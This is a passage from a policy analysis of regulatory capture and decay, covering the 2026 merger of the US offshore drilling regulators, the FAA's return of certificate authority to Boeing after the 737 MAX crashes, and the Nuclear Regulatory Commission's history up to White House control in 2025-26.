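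A year later President Trump ordered the department to reconsider the rule. BSEE's revised version of May 2019 left most of the text alone but changed requirements for well design, cementing, real-time monitoring and equipment for containing a spill on the seabed. By then, according to press reports, the bureau had granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule. Environmental groups sued, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original. President Biden ordered another review in 2021, which found that many provisions of the 2019 version helped keep drilling safe. The rule that followed in August 2023 revised only some of them.

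In February 2026 BSEE proposed to loosen three of the 2023 requirements:

- When a blowout preventer fails, the company must start an investigation within 90 days. The proposal would allow 120 days, as the 2019 version did.
- Companies must send their failure reports to BSEE even if it has chosen an outside body to collect them. Under the proposal, the outside body would be enough.
- Companies must submit the qualifications of the independent experts who check their equipment, and BSEE evaluates them. Under the proposal, companies would keep these records and show them only if BSEE asked.

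BSEE expects no harm to safety from the changes. It says the longer deadline could spare companies from hauling a blowout preventer to the surface early, but it puts the total savings at $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year for the entire offshore industry. No oil company would pay for a lobbying campaign to get a share of that, so Stigler's argument about concentrated gains explains very little here. BSEE attributes the changes to Trump's January 2025 order telling agencies to remove rules that burdened energy production, and to the Interior Department's follow-up order, which listed the 2023 rule by name.

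The first two changes look minor. The third could matter more, because after 2010 the government relied on independent experts to confirm what MMS had accepted on trust, including whether a preventer's rams could cut the drill pipe. BSEE could still check an expert's credentials, but only if its staff decided to ask, and an understaffed office will probably ask less often.

Over ten years, the rule became stricter or looser depending on the president's party, but most of the 2016 text remained. This pattern differs from the slow decay Bernstein described, which would only have loosened the rule.

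### The merger

In 2017, Ryan Zinke, Trump's first interior secretary, publicly considered recombining BOEM and BSEE, but they stayed separate. On 3 April 2026, the Interior Department announced that it would merge them into the Marine Minerals Administration. Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026) notes that the president's budget request, released the same day, included the plan.

The announcement attracted little notice, even in Congress. Several senators still seemed unaware of the plan eleven days later (Stevenson, 2026, *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*). Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that handles the Interior Department's budget, accused Secretary Doug Burgum of ignoring the law by not telling Congress in advance.

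The two bureaus had already shrunk from about 1,500 full-time employees under Biden to about 1,000 in 2026, according to federal personnel data in *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator*. The administration proposed cutting the staff further, to 874. The article describes this as a 20 percent cut, which implies a starting figure closer to 1,100. The same budget proposal would reduce funding by 42 percent and oil spill research by 37 percent. Part of the reduction comes from ending all work on offshore wind, so the loss to oil and gas oversight is smaller than the total.

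A 2025 law required 30 new lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet. BSEE's top safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels" for the leasing it already oversaw. After the press reported his comment, the administration put him on leave. Cruickshank is less worried about staff numbers. He says new lease sales create work only if companies bid and then drill, and that managers could move staff from wind projects.

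On 8 July four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, states that GAO confirmed receiving the request and was deciding whether to take it up. The report adds that the House's spending bill would cut BOEM by 20 percent and BSEE by 11 percent, and that the bill does not mention the merger. Burgum had said at a May hearing that he wanted "more inspectors" and that the savings would come from centralising support staff. On 10 July he signed the order that created the new agency.

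### Coordination or a lost barrier

In the Department of the Interior's order, Burgum complains of duplicated management and says that reviews of Deepwater Horizon traced its root causes mainly to the companies, not to how MMS was organised. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, a trade group, said in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two overlapping agencies administer one law could delay decisions and make them inconsistent.

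Carrigan's findings partly support this case. If BOEM and BSEE worked almost as one agency after 2011, reuniting them should do little damage. But for the same reason, it should save little beyond the cost of some managers and support staff.

The National Commission did blame the companies for the blowout, but Burgum's account of the disaster omits its finding that combining leasing and safety "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" at MMS. Juliette Kayyem, whom Obama chose as a director of the national response to the spill, thinks that in a combined agency the pressure to issue licences "starts to overwhelm" safety. She also objects to efficiency as a goal, because safety rules for a dangerous industry are meant to add friction. But Cruickshank says a merged agency can give safety a high priority if its managers want to.

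The Department of the Interior also promised that the merger would not weaken any rules. Its public web page *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* has the heading "No Regulatory Rollbacks", and Burgum's order keeps every existing regulation in force. That is accurate about the merger itself, but the department was loosening rules separately, starting with the well control proposal in February. In March it proposed to roll back a 2024 rule on the money that companies must set aside to remove old wells and platforms. Within a month of the order, it proposed to ease the 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. According to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*, that rule followed Shell's failed drilling campaigns there and covers equipment to contain a spill and access to a relief rig. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves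 to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, notes that this was the second time a Trump administration had tried to relax safety requirements in the far north.

By November 2026 the Marine Minerals Administration was operating and had completed its first lease sale for seabed mining (The Maritime Executive, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*, 2026). Its internal structure may take longer to settle, since Burgum's order gives the director until April 2027 to finalise it. The director has until July 2027 to report on the safety and inspection programme.

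### Which separations survive

The revenue office remains separate and answers to a different assistant secretary. Burgum says he kept it apart to avoid conflicts of interest. But this separation already existed in practice under MMS, when the royalty staff worked in Colorado.

One director now runs both leasing and safety, which removes the formal barrier between them. When BOEM and BSEE were separate, neither director could overrule the other, so someone above them both had to settle disagreements. The order does tell the new director to set up "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. A safety division with its own chief and budget might preserve much of what the split achieved, but a later director could abolish it more quietly than Burgum abolished BSEE.

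The safety rules have lasted better than the agency structure. Safety management programmes and independent checks on blowout preventers are still compulsory. The department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, or roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures it oversees. The count doesn't measure how thorough the inspections were, and it may drop if staffing keeps falling. Still, it makes it unlikely that the regulator had simply stopped regulating. Downs expected institutions created in a period of alarm to persist, and his prediction fits the rules better than the agencies.

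The merger would count as recapture under Carpenter and Moss's standard only if someone showed that the oil industry sought it and helped to bring it about. James Noe, the Holland & Knight lawyer who denied that the industry had pushed for the merger, represents Milito's trade group, which welcomed it. The group's welcome doesn't show that the industry caused the merger. The evidence of industry influence is better for the rollback of the rule on clean-up money. Offshore magazine's *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026) puts companies' savings from the rollback at about $484 million a year, and quotes a trade group that thanked the administration for "listening to the concerns of independent producers". But the rule mainly protects taxpayers from clean-up bills and does little to prevent blowouts.

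Efficiency probably explains part of the merger, since some management was duplicated. It does not explain a large cut to oil spill research, or why the department would shrink its safety staff just as Congress ordered more lease sales. The most likely explanation is political direction. The president had promised more drilling, and he ordered his agencies to remove obstacles to it and published both the orders and the budget to carry them out. Carpenter and Moss allow for deregulation that voters have approved, but that may not cover the merger itself, since several senators had not heard of it and the administration placed on leave the regulator who warned about staffing.

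## Boeing's delegated authority after the crashes

Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which lets a unit of Boeing employees perform certification tasks for the FAA, but tightened its rules. Separately, the FAA stopped letting the unit issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. Boeing regained that authority in full in July 2026.

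### What Congress changed

In a 2018 law, Congress instructed the FAA to certify aircraft faster, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. The 2020 Act repealed those instructions, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). The Act also required the FAA to approve the people whom manufacturers choose as unit members. Companies may no longer put undue pressure on these members or give them work unrelated to certification, and the FAA can seek fines from companies that do.

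The Act also limited what the FAA can delegate. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, explained that the FAA cannot hand Boeing certification work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will use them. The crashes happened partly because Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react when an automatic flight-control system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down.

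Some of the Act's other measures were temporary. It set up a 24-member expert panel to review how manufacturers used ODA, but the panel dissolved after it reported. The FAA had to brief Congress on ODA units every 90 days, but only until the end of fiscal year 2023. An extra $27 million a year for hiring engineers and inspectors covered the same period. Much of the scrutiny Congress had set up therefore expired before the FAA decided whether to trust Boeing again.

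### Who certified finished aircraft

A type certificate approves a design, and an airworthiness certificate approves one finished aircraft for flight. Boeing lost and regained only the power to issue airworthiness certificates, as the table shows.

| Period | 737 MAX | 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 November 2019 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |
| To 14 February 2022 | FAA | Boeing's unit |
| To 28 September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
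| To 19 July 2026 | Alternating weeks, for some aircraft | Alternating weeks, for some aircraft |
| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |

Boeing still cannot approve the design of a new model such as the MAX 7 or MAX 10 (View from the Wing, *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*). A stricter final inspection would not have prevented the two crashes, because the inspector checks that an aircraft matches its approved design, and MCAS was part of that design.

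Final inspections can catch other faults. At a 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), Senator Tammy Duckworth described a cockpit alert that did not work on most MAX jets, in violation of the approved design. She said Boeing's unit had known about the fault but not told the FAA.

### The attempt to return authority in 2023

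In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue certificates for both aircraft again. The official who drafted the request said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, tested that claim against the FAA's records.

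The auditors fitted a trend line to the number of problems FAA inspectors found in final 737 inspections. The line rose by 0.091 problems per inspection each month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three more problems per aircraft by the end. Inspectors may have become more thorough, but even then the data did not show the steady improvement the official had reported. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

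The auditors also asked what criteria the FAA would use to decide whether to return the authority. FAA officials said criteria existed but could not produce them.

The managers behind the request were also unaware of open investigations into pressure on unit members. Boeing had reported 34 allegations, and the FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. Managers overseeing the inspectors who issued certificates told the auditors that unit members were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, because Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without the certificate. When Boeing's unit did these inspections, the company could present an aircraft at any time, and inspectors might have too little time to check it before delivery. The FAA had fixed this problem by scheduling inspections in advance.

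### The door plug

The FAA's senior officials had not yet approved the request when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused exit. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets, and a photograph taken after they closed it shows no retaining bolts in three places. Cantwell later noted that the fuselage had arrived with the damaged rivets in the same month that FAA officials proposed restoring Boeing's authority.

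The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate for four years before this accident, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes Boeing's loss of that authority to the accident. An FAA employee must therefore have approved the aircraft, which Boeing had delivered about two months earlier. By the final inspection, the cabin lining had probably covered the place where the bolts were missing. The accident is thus better evidence that someone needs to watch the work while it is still visible than that FAA employees make the final inspection safe.

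The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Fidelity's *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*, and sent more inspectors to the factories. In June 2024 Michael Whitaker, then FAA administrator, admitted to the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections.

The DOT Office of Inspector General detailed the weakness that autumn. In three years the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, when its rules required only 54. But inspectors largely chose for themselves what to look at, and seldom visited outside the weekday first shift. At the 737 factory they recorded 107 problems with inspection and testing and classed only three as systemic. Boeing did not have to look for the root cause of problems classed as isolated, which included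 a fault in work instructions it used on every aircraft. Poor methods explain these findings better than regulatory capture does, because a captured agency would probably not have done so many more audits than required.

### The expert panel

The panel required by the 2020 Act reported in February 2024, seven weeks after the blowout. Over almost a year, it had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed 250 employees at six sites. Its members included representatives of manufacturers, unions, airlines, NASA and the FAA. One member, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the second crash. No member filed a dissenting view, although the Act allowed it.

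The panel found that Boeing had not supplied objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched the company's descriptions. It thought that reorganising the ODA unit had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against unit members. Although Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents, AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* quotes its remark that serious quality problems kept becoming public during the review, which added to its doubts that Boeing's safety messages were reaching the whole workforce.

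The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted all of them in a September 2024 statement on its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), and said it was tracking whether each one was completed.

Senators disagreed about what should follow. Duckworth blamed the FAA as well as Boeing, arguing that when a regulator does nothing about bad conduct, the company learns that it is acceptable. Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, agreed that Boeing's safety culture needed drastic improvement, but warned against hurried legislation while the FAA was still carrying out the 2020 Act. He also considered ODA important to American competitiveness.

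Boeing employees also complained. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told another Senate hearing that April that his managers had told him to shut up after he had raised quality concerns for three years, Fortune reported. Boeing (2025), a safety report, cites improving results from a 2024 survey of the company's unit members. A company's own survey is weak evidence of whether its staff feel free to speak, though complaints from before 2025 don't establish what conditions were like later.

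### The conditions for returning authority

The FAA set conditions for Boeing more than once, but never published a measurable one. In 2019 it said it would keep issuing MAX certificates itself until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes". In May 2022 it renewed Boeing's whole ODA for three years instead of the usual five. Ian Won, who managed the FAA office overseeing Boeing, wrote that the agency would expect proof of improvement before the next renewal in several areas, including freedom from interference, self-audits and prompt correction of faults.

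In October 2024 the auditors recommended "specific and measurable criteria" that Boeing would have to meet before the FAA gave any authority back. The FAA agreed and promised to have them ready by 30 September 2025. In April 2025 Cantwell asked the FAA to show whether Boeing had met Won's conditions, and to explain any new criteria.

The FAA renewed the ODA for another three years from 1 June 2025. *Boeing Gets 3-Year Extension From FAA To Perform Specific Safety Checks In-House* (Gill, 2025) reports that the agency had assessed Boeing's safeguards against interference and its ability to audit itself. Both were among Won's conditions, so the FAA judged the renewal partly on terms it had announced three years earlier. But without a threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether Boeing met those terms, or by how much.

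In late September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing would issue certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA 2025). The arrangement began on 29 September, one day before the deadline for the measurable criteria. The FAA cited a thorough review of production quality in its announcement but gave no criteria. It may have set them internally, but if so, the public and Boeing's critics could not check the decision against them.

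The FAA was evidently still willing to punish Boeing. Earlier that month it had said it was seeking $3.1 million in fines from the company, according to KUOW's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

### What the alternating weeks tested

The alternating weeks were better designed than the 2023 proposal. Managers who wanted to return the authority had told the auditors that they could not judge Boeing's measures to prevent undue pressure until its employees were doing final inspections again. Alternating weeks let the FAA watch those employees do inspections and compare their results with its own.

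Suppose FAA inspectors find an average of six problems per aircraft in the weeks they inspect. If Boeing's unit also finds six in its weeks, it is probably inspecting about as carefully, since the same factory built the aircraft. If it finds two, it is probably missing problems or letting them pass. Matching counts would not show that the aircraft are improving, though, because both groups might have found only three problems per aircraft a year earlier.

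In July 2026 the FAA (2026) described production quality as consistent, reported "comparable production quality findings" from the two sets of inspections over eight months, and gave Boeing the task back for all MAX and 787 aircraft. The announcement does not give the number of aircraft inspected, the number of problems each side found, or how large a difference would have counted as a failure. The FAA had misjudged the trend in its own inspection data three years earlier, so its confidence alone is a poor substitute for those figures.

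Even with full figures, the comparison would have limits. At 38 aircraft a month, each side would inspect about 150 MAX jets in eight months, enough to reveal a large difference in common faults but not in a fault that affects one aircraft in a thousand. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing its unit's results with the agency's own. This may have discouraged managers from pressing unit members to hurry, a protection that ended with the trial.

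### Whether the return counts as decay

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, argues that inspectors do more good earlier in production than at the end. According to Airways, he said during the alternating weeks that Boeing still needed to do more before it regained full authority, and that he wanted government staff deeper inside the factories. The door plug case supports his argument, since an inspector on the factory floor had a better chance of seeing the missing bolts than one at the end of production.

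View from the Wing argues more broadly for delegation because the FAA's roughly 400 certification engineers cannot match the expertise of more than 40,000 at Boeing. This supports delegating design work more than it supports delegating final inspections, which the FAA did itself for years. The decision to delegate final inspections should depend mainly on whether the same staff would prevent more accidents elsewhere.

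The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit Boeing, watch critical assembly work, follow quality trends and assess the company's safety culture. It has not said how many inspectors will move to the production line, or whether they will re-inspect a sample of the aircraft that Boeing certifies. Its 2024 timetable called for a structured audit plan by March 2026, better systems for recording audits and tracking repeated faults by September 2027, and inspectors trained on those systems by March 2028. Boeing therefore regained its authority before the FAA was due to finish fixing the surveillance that is supposed to make the final inspection less important.

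The return of certificate authority to Boeing looks more like a reform working than like decay, though the evidence is incomplete. The 2020 Act did not require the FAA to keep issuing certificates itself, and the Act's rules on unit members and critical design features still apply. The FAA withheld the authority for the MAX for almost six years, tested a partial return before a full one, and can withdraw it again. If inspectors move to the factory floor, oversight may be stronger than it was in 2023, when the FAA signed every certificate.

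Boeing also had much to gain, because faster deliveries would improve its finances, and the Trump administration had made the company a focus of its plans to revive American manufacturing. A motive alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, and without the inspection figures it is hard to test whether the decision left the public worse off.

The FAA gave Congress little notice before fully returning Boeing's certificate authority. It told Congress by email on a Friday, and the change took effect the following Monday, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA returning ticketing authority to Boeing for 737 MAX, 787 planes*. The FAA must decide by mid-2028 whether to renew Boeing's whole ODA, but it announced no date for reviewing the return of certificate authority itself.

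## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1975

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States and writes their safety rules. The president nominates its five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power, 36 years before the Interior Department separated offshore safety regulation from leasing. Only Congress can abolish the NRC, whereas an interior secretary could undo the offshore split by order. Even so, President Trump brought the commission under much closer White House control in 2025 without a change in the statute.

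### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC found it difficult to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry.

The two duties conflicted in 1956 over Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned for a site near Detroit. The AEC had not finished its safety review when its chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway. Years later a cooling fault melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating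 Change and Changing Regulation*. They write for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a non-profit that wants more nuclear power.

In the 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, which left each employee with about four times as much work. The average wait for a construction licence rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities complained that the AEC was slow, and critics complained that its rules were weak. According to the NRC, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. The NRC began work on 19 January 1975, and promotion went to a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

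### Three Mile Island and the resident inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. President Carter appointed a commission of experts for and against nuclear power to investigate. The commission criticized the NRC for putting licensing ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's regulators had come from the AEC, and the commission found that some of the "old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in important offices below the top.

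After the accident, the NRC shifted its attention from licensing new reactors to overseeing the ones already running. It stationed two resident inspectors at every plant and tightened the training rules for operators. It also opened an office to collect operating data from all plants, which made it easier to notice faults that recurred at several of them. The plants' owners founded their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

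A resident inspector works at the plant every day and can watch a repair as it happens. MMS inspectors, who had to telephone before they landed on a platform, seldom had that chance. But resident inspectors also spend years among the people they inspect, a situation Elizabeth Birnbaum thought had weakened MMS. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Fines are a crude measure of strictness, since plants may have broken more rules once there were more rules to break. Still, Downs's cycle suggests that enforcement should have eased by eight years after the accident, and the fines show no sign of that.

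### The budget threat of 1998

Plant operators resented the new approach. In 1994 several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the NRC. The firm concluded that the NRC's rules kept plants safe but that its inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41 percent reported retribution from the NRC for refusing a request. Some caution is warranted because the utilities commissioned the work. But a year later the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on what mattered most for safety.

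GAO made the opposite complaint in 1997, faulting the NRC for failing to make owners correct safety problems and for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the NRC appeared to Congress "both captured and capricious".

In July 1998 the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, described nearly twenty years of failed reform to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted a "risk-informed" approach. NRC chair Shirley Jackson replied that the agency was already developing one, and the NRC had endorsed the approach in a 1995 policy statement.

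Under a risk-informed approach, engineers identify the chains of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely each one is. Inspectors then spend most of their time on the most likely and most harmful ones. For example, a backup pump that will not start matters more than a missing signature on a maintenance form, even if both break a rule.

The NRC suspended its existing assessment programme, tried a new one at eight reactors and adopted it nationally in 2000 as the Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC now grades each problem by its importance to safety and steps up its response as the grades get worse.

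The industry asked for this change and the budget threat probably hastened it, so it meets Carpenter and Moss's test of industry action fairly easily. It is harder to show that the public lost by it. A former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the NRC, praised the new system. American reactors had also become much more reliable, going from operating just over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s to passing 90 percent by 2000, though most of that improvement came before the new system began.

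### Davis-Besse

The new inspection system had been running for little more than a year when it faced a serious test at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's nuclear plant in northwestern Ohio. Control rods enter this type of reactor through tubes in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In 2001 the NRC had reason to suspect that some of Davis-Besse's tubes had cracked, because owners of similar plants had found cracks in theirs.

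NRC staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for inspection by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy objected that the plant could run safely until its planned refuelling at the end of March. The two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, and the NRC shelved the order, according to a critical account posted by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

On 7 March, with the plant shut, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor lid. Boric acid in cooling water leaking from the cracked tubes had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the water inside. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

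The hole had been growing for years, so an inspection in December would have found it too. The delay mattered because the lining could have burst in the extra weeks. The larger failure was that the NRC's inspectors at the plant had not caught the problem earlier. GAO found that they had seen signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised how serious these were. The NRC also concentrated its inspections on what it thought were the greatest risks, and it inspected the plant less because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer.

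On 30 December 2002, the NRC's inspector general reported that senior safety officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown, as CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* put it. According to ENR, a construction industry magazine, the inspector general also found that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy.

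In its formal reply, the NRC (2003) called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". It argued that the staff had prudently prepared an order for a situation that never arose, and that it was unfair to treat their preparation as evidence of wrongdoing. This argument answers the suggestion that someone improperly suppressed the order, but not the finding about costs.

The inspector general did not accuse the staff of acting for private gain. According to the finding, as reproduced in the NRC's reply, considering the owner's costs was consistent with the agency's performance goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it licensed. The industry had been asking for such reductions throughout the 1990s. This resembles what Kwak calls cultural capture. FirstEnergy's resistance to the order also meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry take action. But this was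 one decision, and their definition requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

The NRC tightened its oversight after a near miss. It trained its inspectors to detect corrosion and leakage, and changed its reviews to recognise sooner when an owner was putting safety second.

### From the Fukushima task force to the 2019 rule

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. An NRC task force made twelve recommendations that July. One was that American plants should recalculate the worst floods and earthquakes they might face, and strengthen their defences where the new figures were worse, because many relied on estimates several decades old. Others dealt with what a plant should do if it lost all power for a long time.

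In 2012 the NRC ordered owners to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor after its normal power supply failed. It also told them to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners approved a permanent rule by three votes to two. The staff's draft required owners to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards, but the majority removed that requirement. The final rule requires protection only against the hazards assumed in each plant's original design.

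The majority preferred to deal with new hazards plant by plant, and many owners had already made changes voluntarily. Jeffrey Baran, one of the two dissenters, objected that plants would have to prepare only for outdated hazards instead of the ones current science predicts. Voluntary measures can work well for years, but a later owner can drop them, as the history of offshore safety programmes suggests.

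Eight years after Fukushima, the NRC had made the emergency equipment compulsory but left out the part of the reform whose cost was hardest to predict. This fits Downs's view that reforms lose support once people realise what they cost. It doesn't show whether the industry changed the commissioners' minds or they already agreed with it.

### Too lax or too strict?

Gregory Jaczko, who chaired the NRC from 2009 to 2012, thinks the industry has too much influence over the agency. In 2012 he cast the only vote against licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, because the licence did not require the owner to make the changes recommended after Fukushima. The Union of Concerned Scientists has made similar criticisms for decades. Davis-Besse is the strongest evidence for this view, and the 2019 rule and GAO's 1997 findings also support it.

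The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours nuclear power, accuses the NRC of the opposite fault, counting the risks of reactors but not the harm from the fossil fuels that people burn instead. Others who hold this view point to delays in licensing and construction. Beaver Valley Unit 1, a Pennsylvania reactor, got its operating licence six years after its construction permit. For Unit 2, the gap was thirteen years, from 1974 to 1987. Requirements changed during its construction, and each change could mean redoing part of the plant.

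Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. When interest revived in the 2000s, Congress raised the NRC's budget from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff grew by about a third to handle the work. Utilities applied to build 28 reactors but started building only four. By then the recession had reduced demand for electricity and shale gas had lowered its price. Longstreth and colleagues, who want faster licensing, attribute the failure partly to security rules and regulatory practices, but more to the market.

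Both charges could be true, because they concern different decisions. When the NRC is slow to act, new reactors go unbuilt and damaged ones keep running. An agency that hesitates in both cases will look too strict to people who want to build reactors and too lax to people who live near old ones. A 1997 report by the NRC's inspector general describes another way to draw both criticisms. After a controversy over rule-breaking at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the agency began enforcing every requirement strictly, and so gave more attention to matters of little importance to safety.

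By 2024, Congress had largely sided with the builders. With support from both parties, it passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to add to its mission that it should not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. In January 2025 the commission adopted a new mission statement that describes protecting the public by "enabling" safe nuclear technology. These changes moved the NRC partway back toward the AEC's old duty to promote nuclear power.

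### White House control

Trump changed who directs the NRC as well as what it should do. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to a White House office for review before publishing them. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), the public sees an NRC draft only after the commission and the White House office agree on it. If they cannot agree, the president decides.

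On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". It gave the agency 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The order also called for:

- deadlines for licensing decisions, with limits on the fees the NRC can charge as a way of enforcing them;
- a faster route to a commercial licence for reactors that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has already approved;
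- a less burdensome version of the inspection system from 2000;
- fewer staff outside reactor licensing;
- a review of the rule that exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which rests on the assumption that even a tiny dose carries some risk of cancer.

Three weeks later, the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson that it had ended his appointment. Hanson, a Democrat, had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce and called the dismissal illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican who had voted with the majority for the 2019 rule, resigned that summer. She cited family reasons, but people who had spoken to her told Camacho that she was either protesting the administration or expecting it to fire her.

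Their departures left one Republican and two Democrats on the commission until December. The Democrats might have used their majority to resist the president that autumn, but they had just seen him fire a colleague, and much of the influence over the agency did not depend on commission votes.

A steering committee now recommends changes to the NRC and presses the commissioners to act. According to two people familiar with the agency, its members are the NRC's top career manager, its general counsel, who came from the Department of Energy, and Seth Cohen, a senior legal adviser who still works at the department. Adam Blake is the NRC's lead official from the Department of Government Efficiency, the office Trump set up to cut federal spending. Two Energy Department officials said he has not told commissioners how to vote on specific matters. Three current officials said the NRC makes major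 decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction.

Most of these accounts are anonymous, but David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators in September 2025 that Cohen had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors approved by the Energy Department and the Pentagon. Wright said he had told Cohen that the NRC didn't rubber-stamp anything. Another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had misrepresented a proposal for the agencies to review reactors at the same time.

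The law that split the AEC is still in force, and the NRC still issues the licences, but the department that promotes nuclear power now helps to direct the NRC's work. Officials work around the legal barrier between promotion and regulation, whereas in the offshore case a merger had removed the formal barrier.

### Fewer staff and faster licences

The NRC lost more than 10 percent of its staff in the first year of Trump's term. About a third of those who left took government buyouts, and the rest resigned or lost their jobs. In February 2026 the agency began a reorganisation that includes a new office for advanced reactors and is due to finish that September. The White House then proposed to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most experienced people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes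 rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

Ho Nieh, a Republican whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, defends the changes by pointing to results. In NRC (2026), a statement marking the order's first year, he called it "the catalyst" for a set of rules meant to speed up the safe deployment of nuclear technology. During that year the agency issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower. It also allowed the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to return to service and renewed the licences of 18 reactors. One of those renewal reviews took less than 12 months, the fastest ever.

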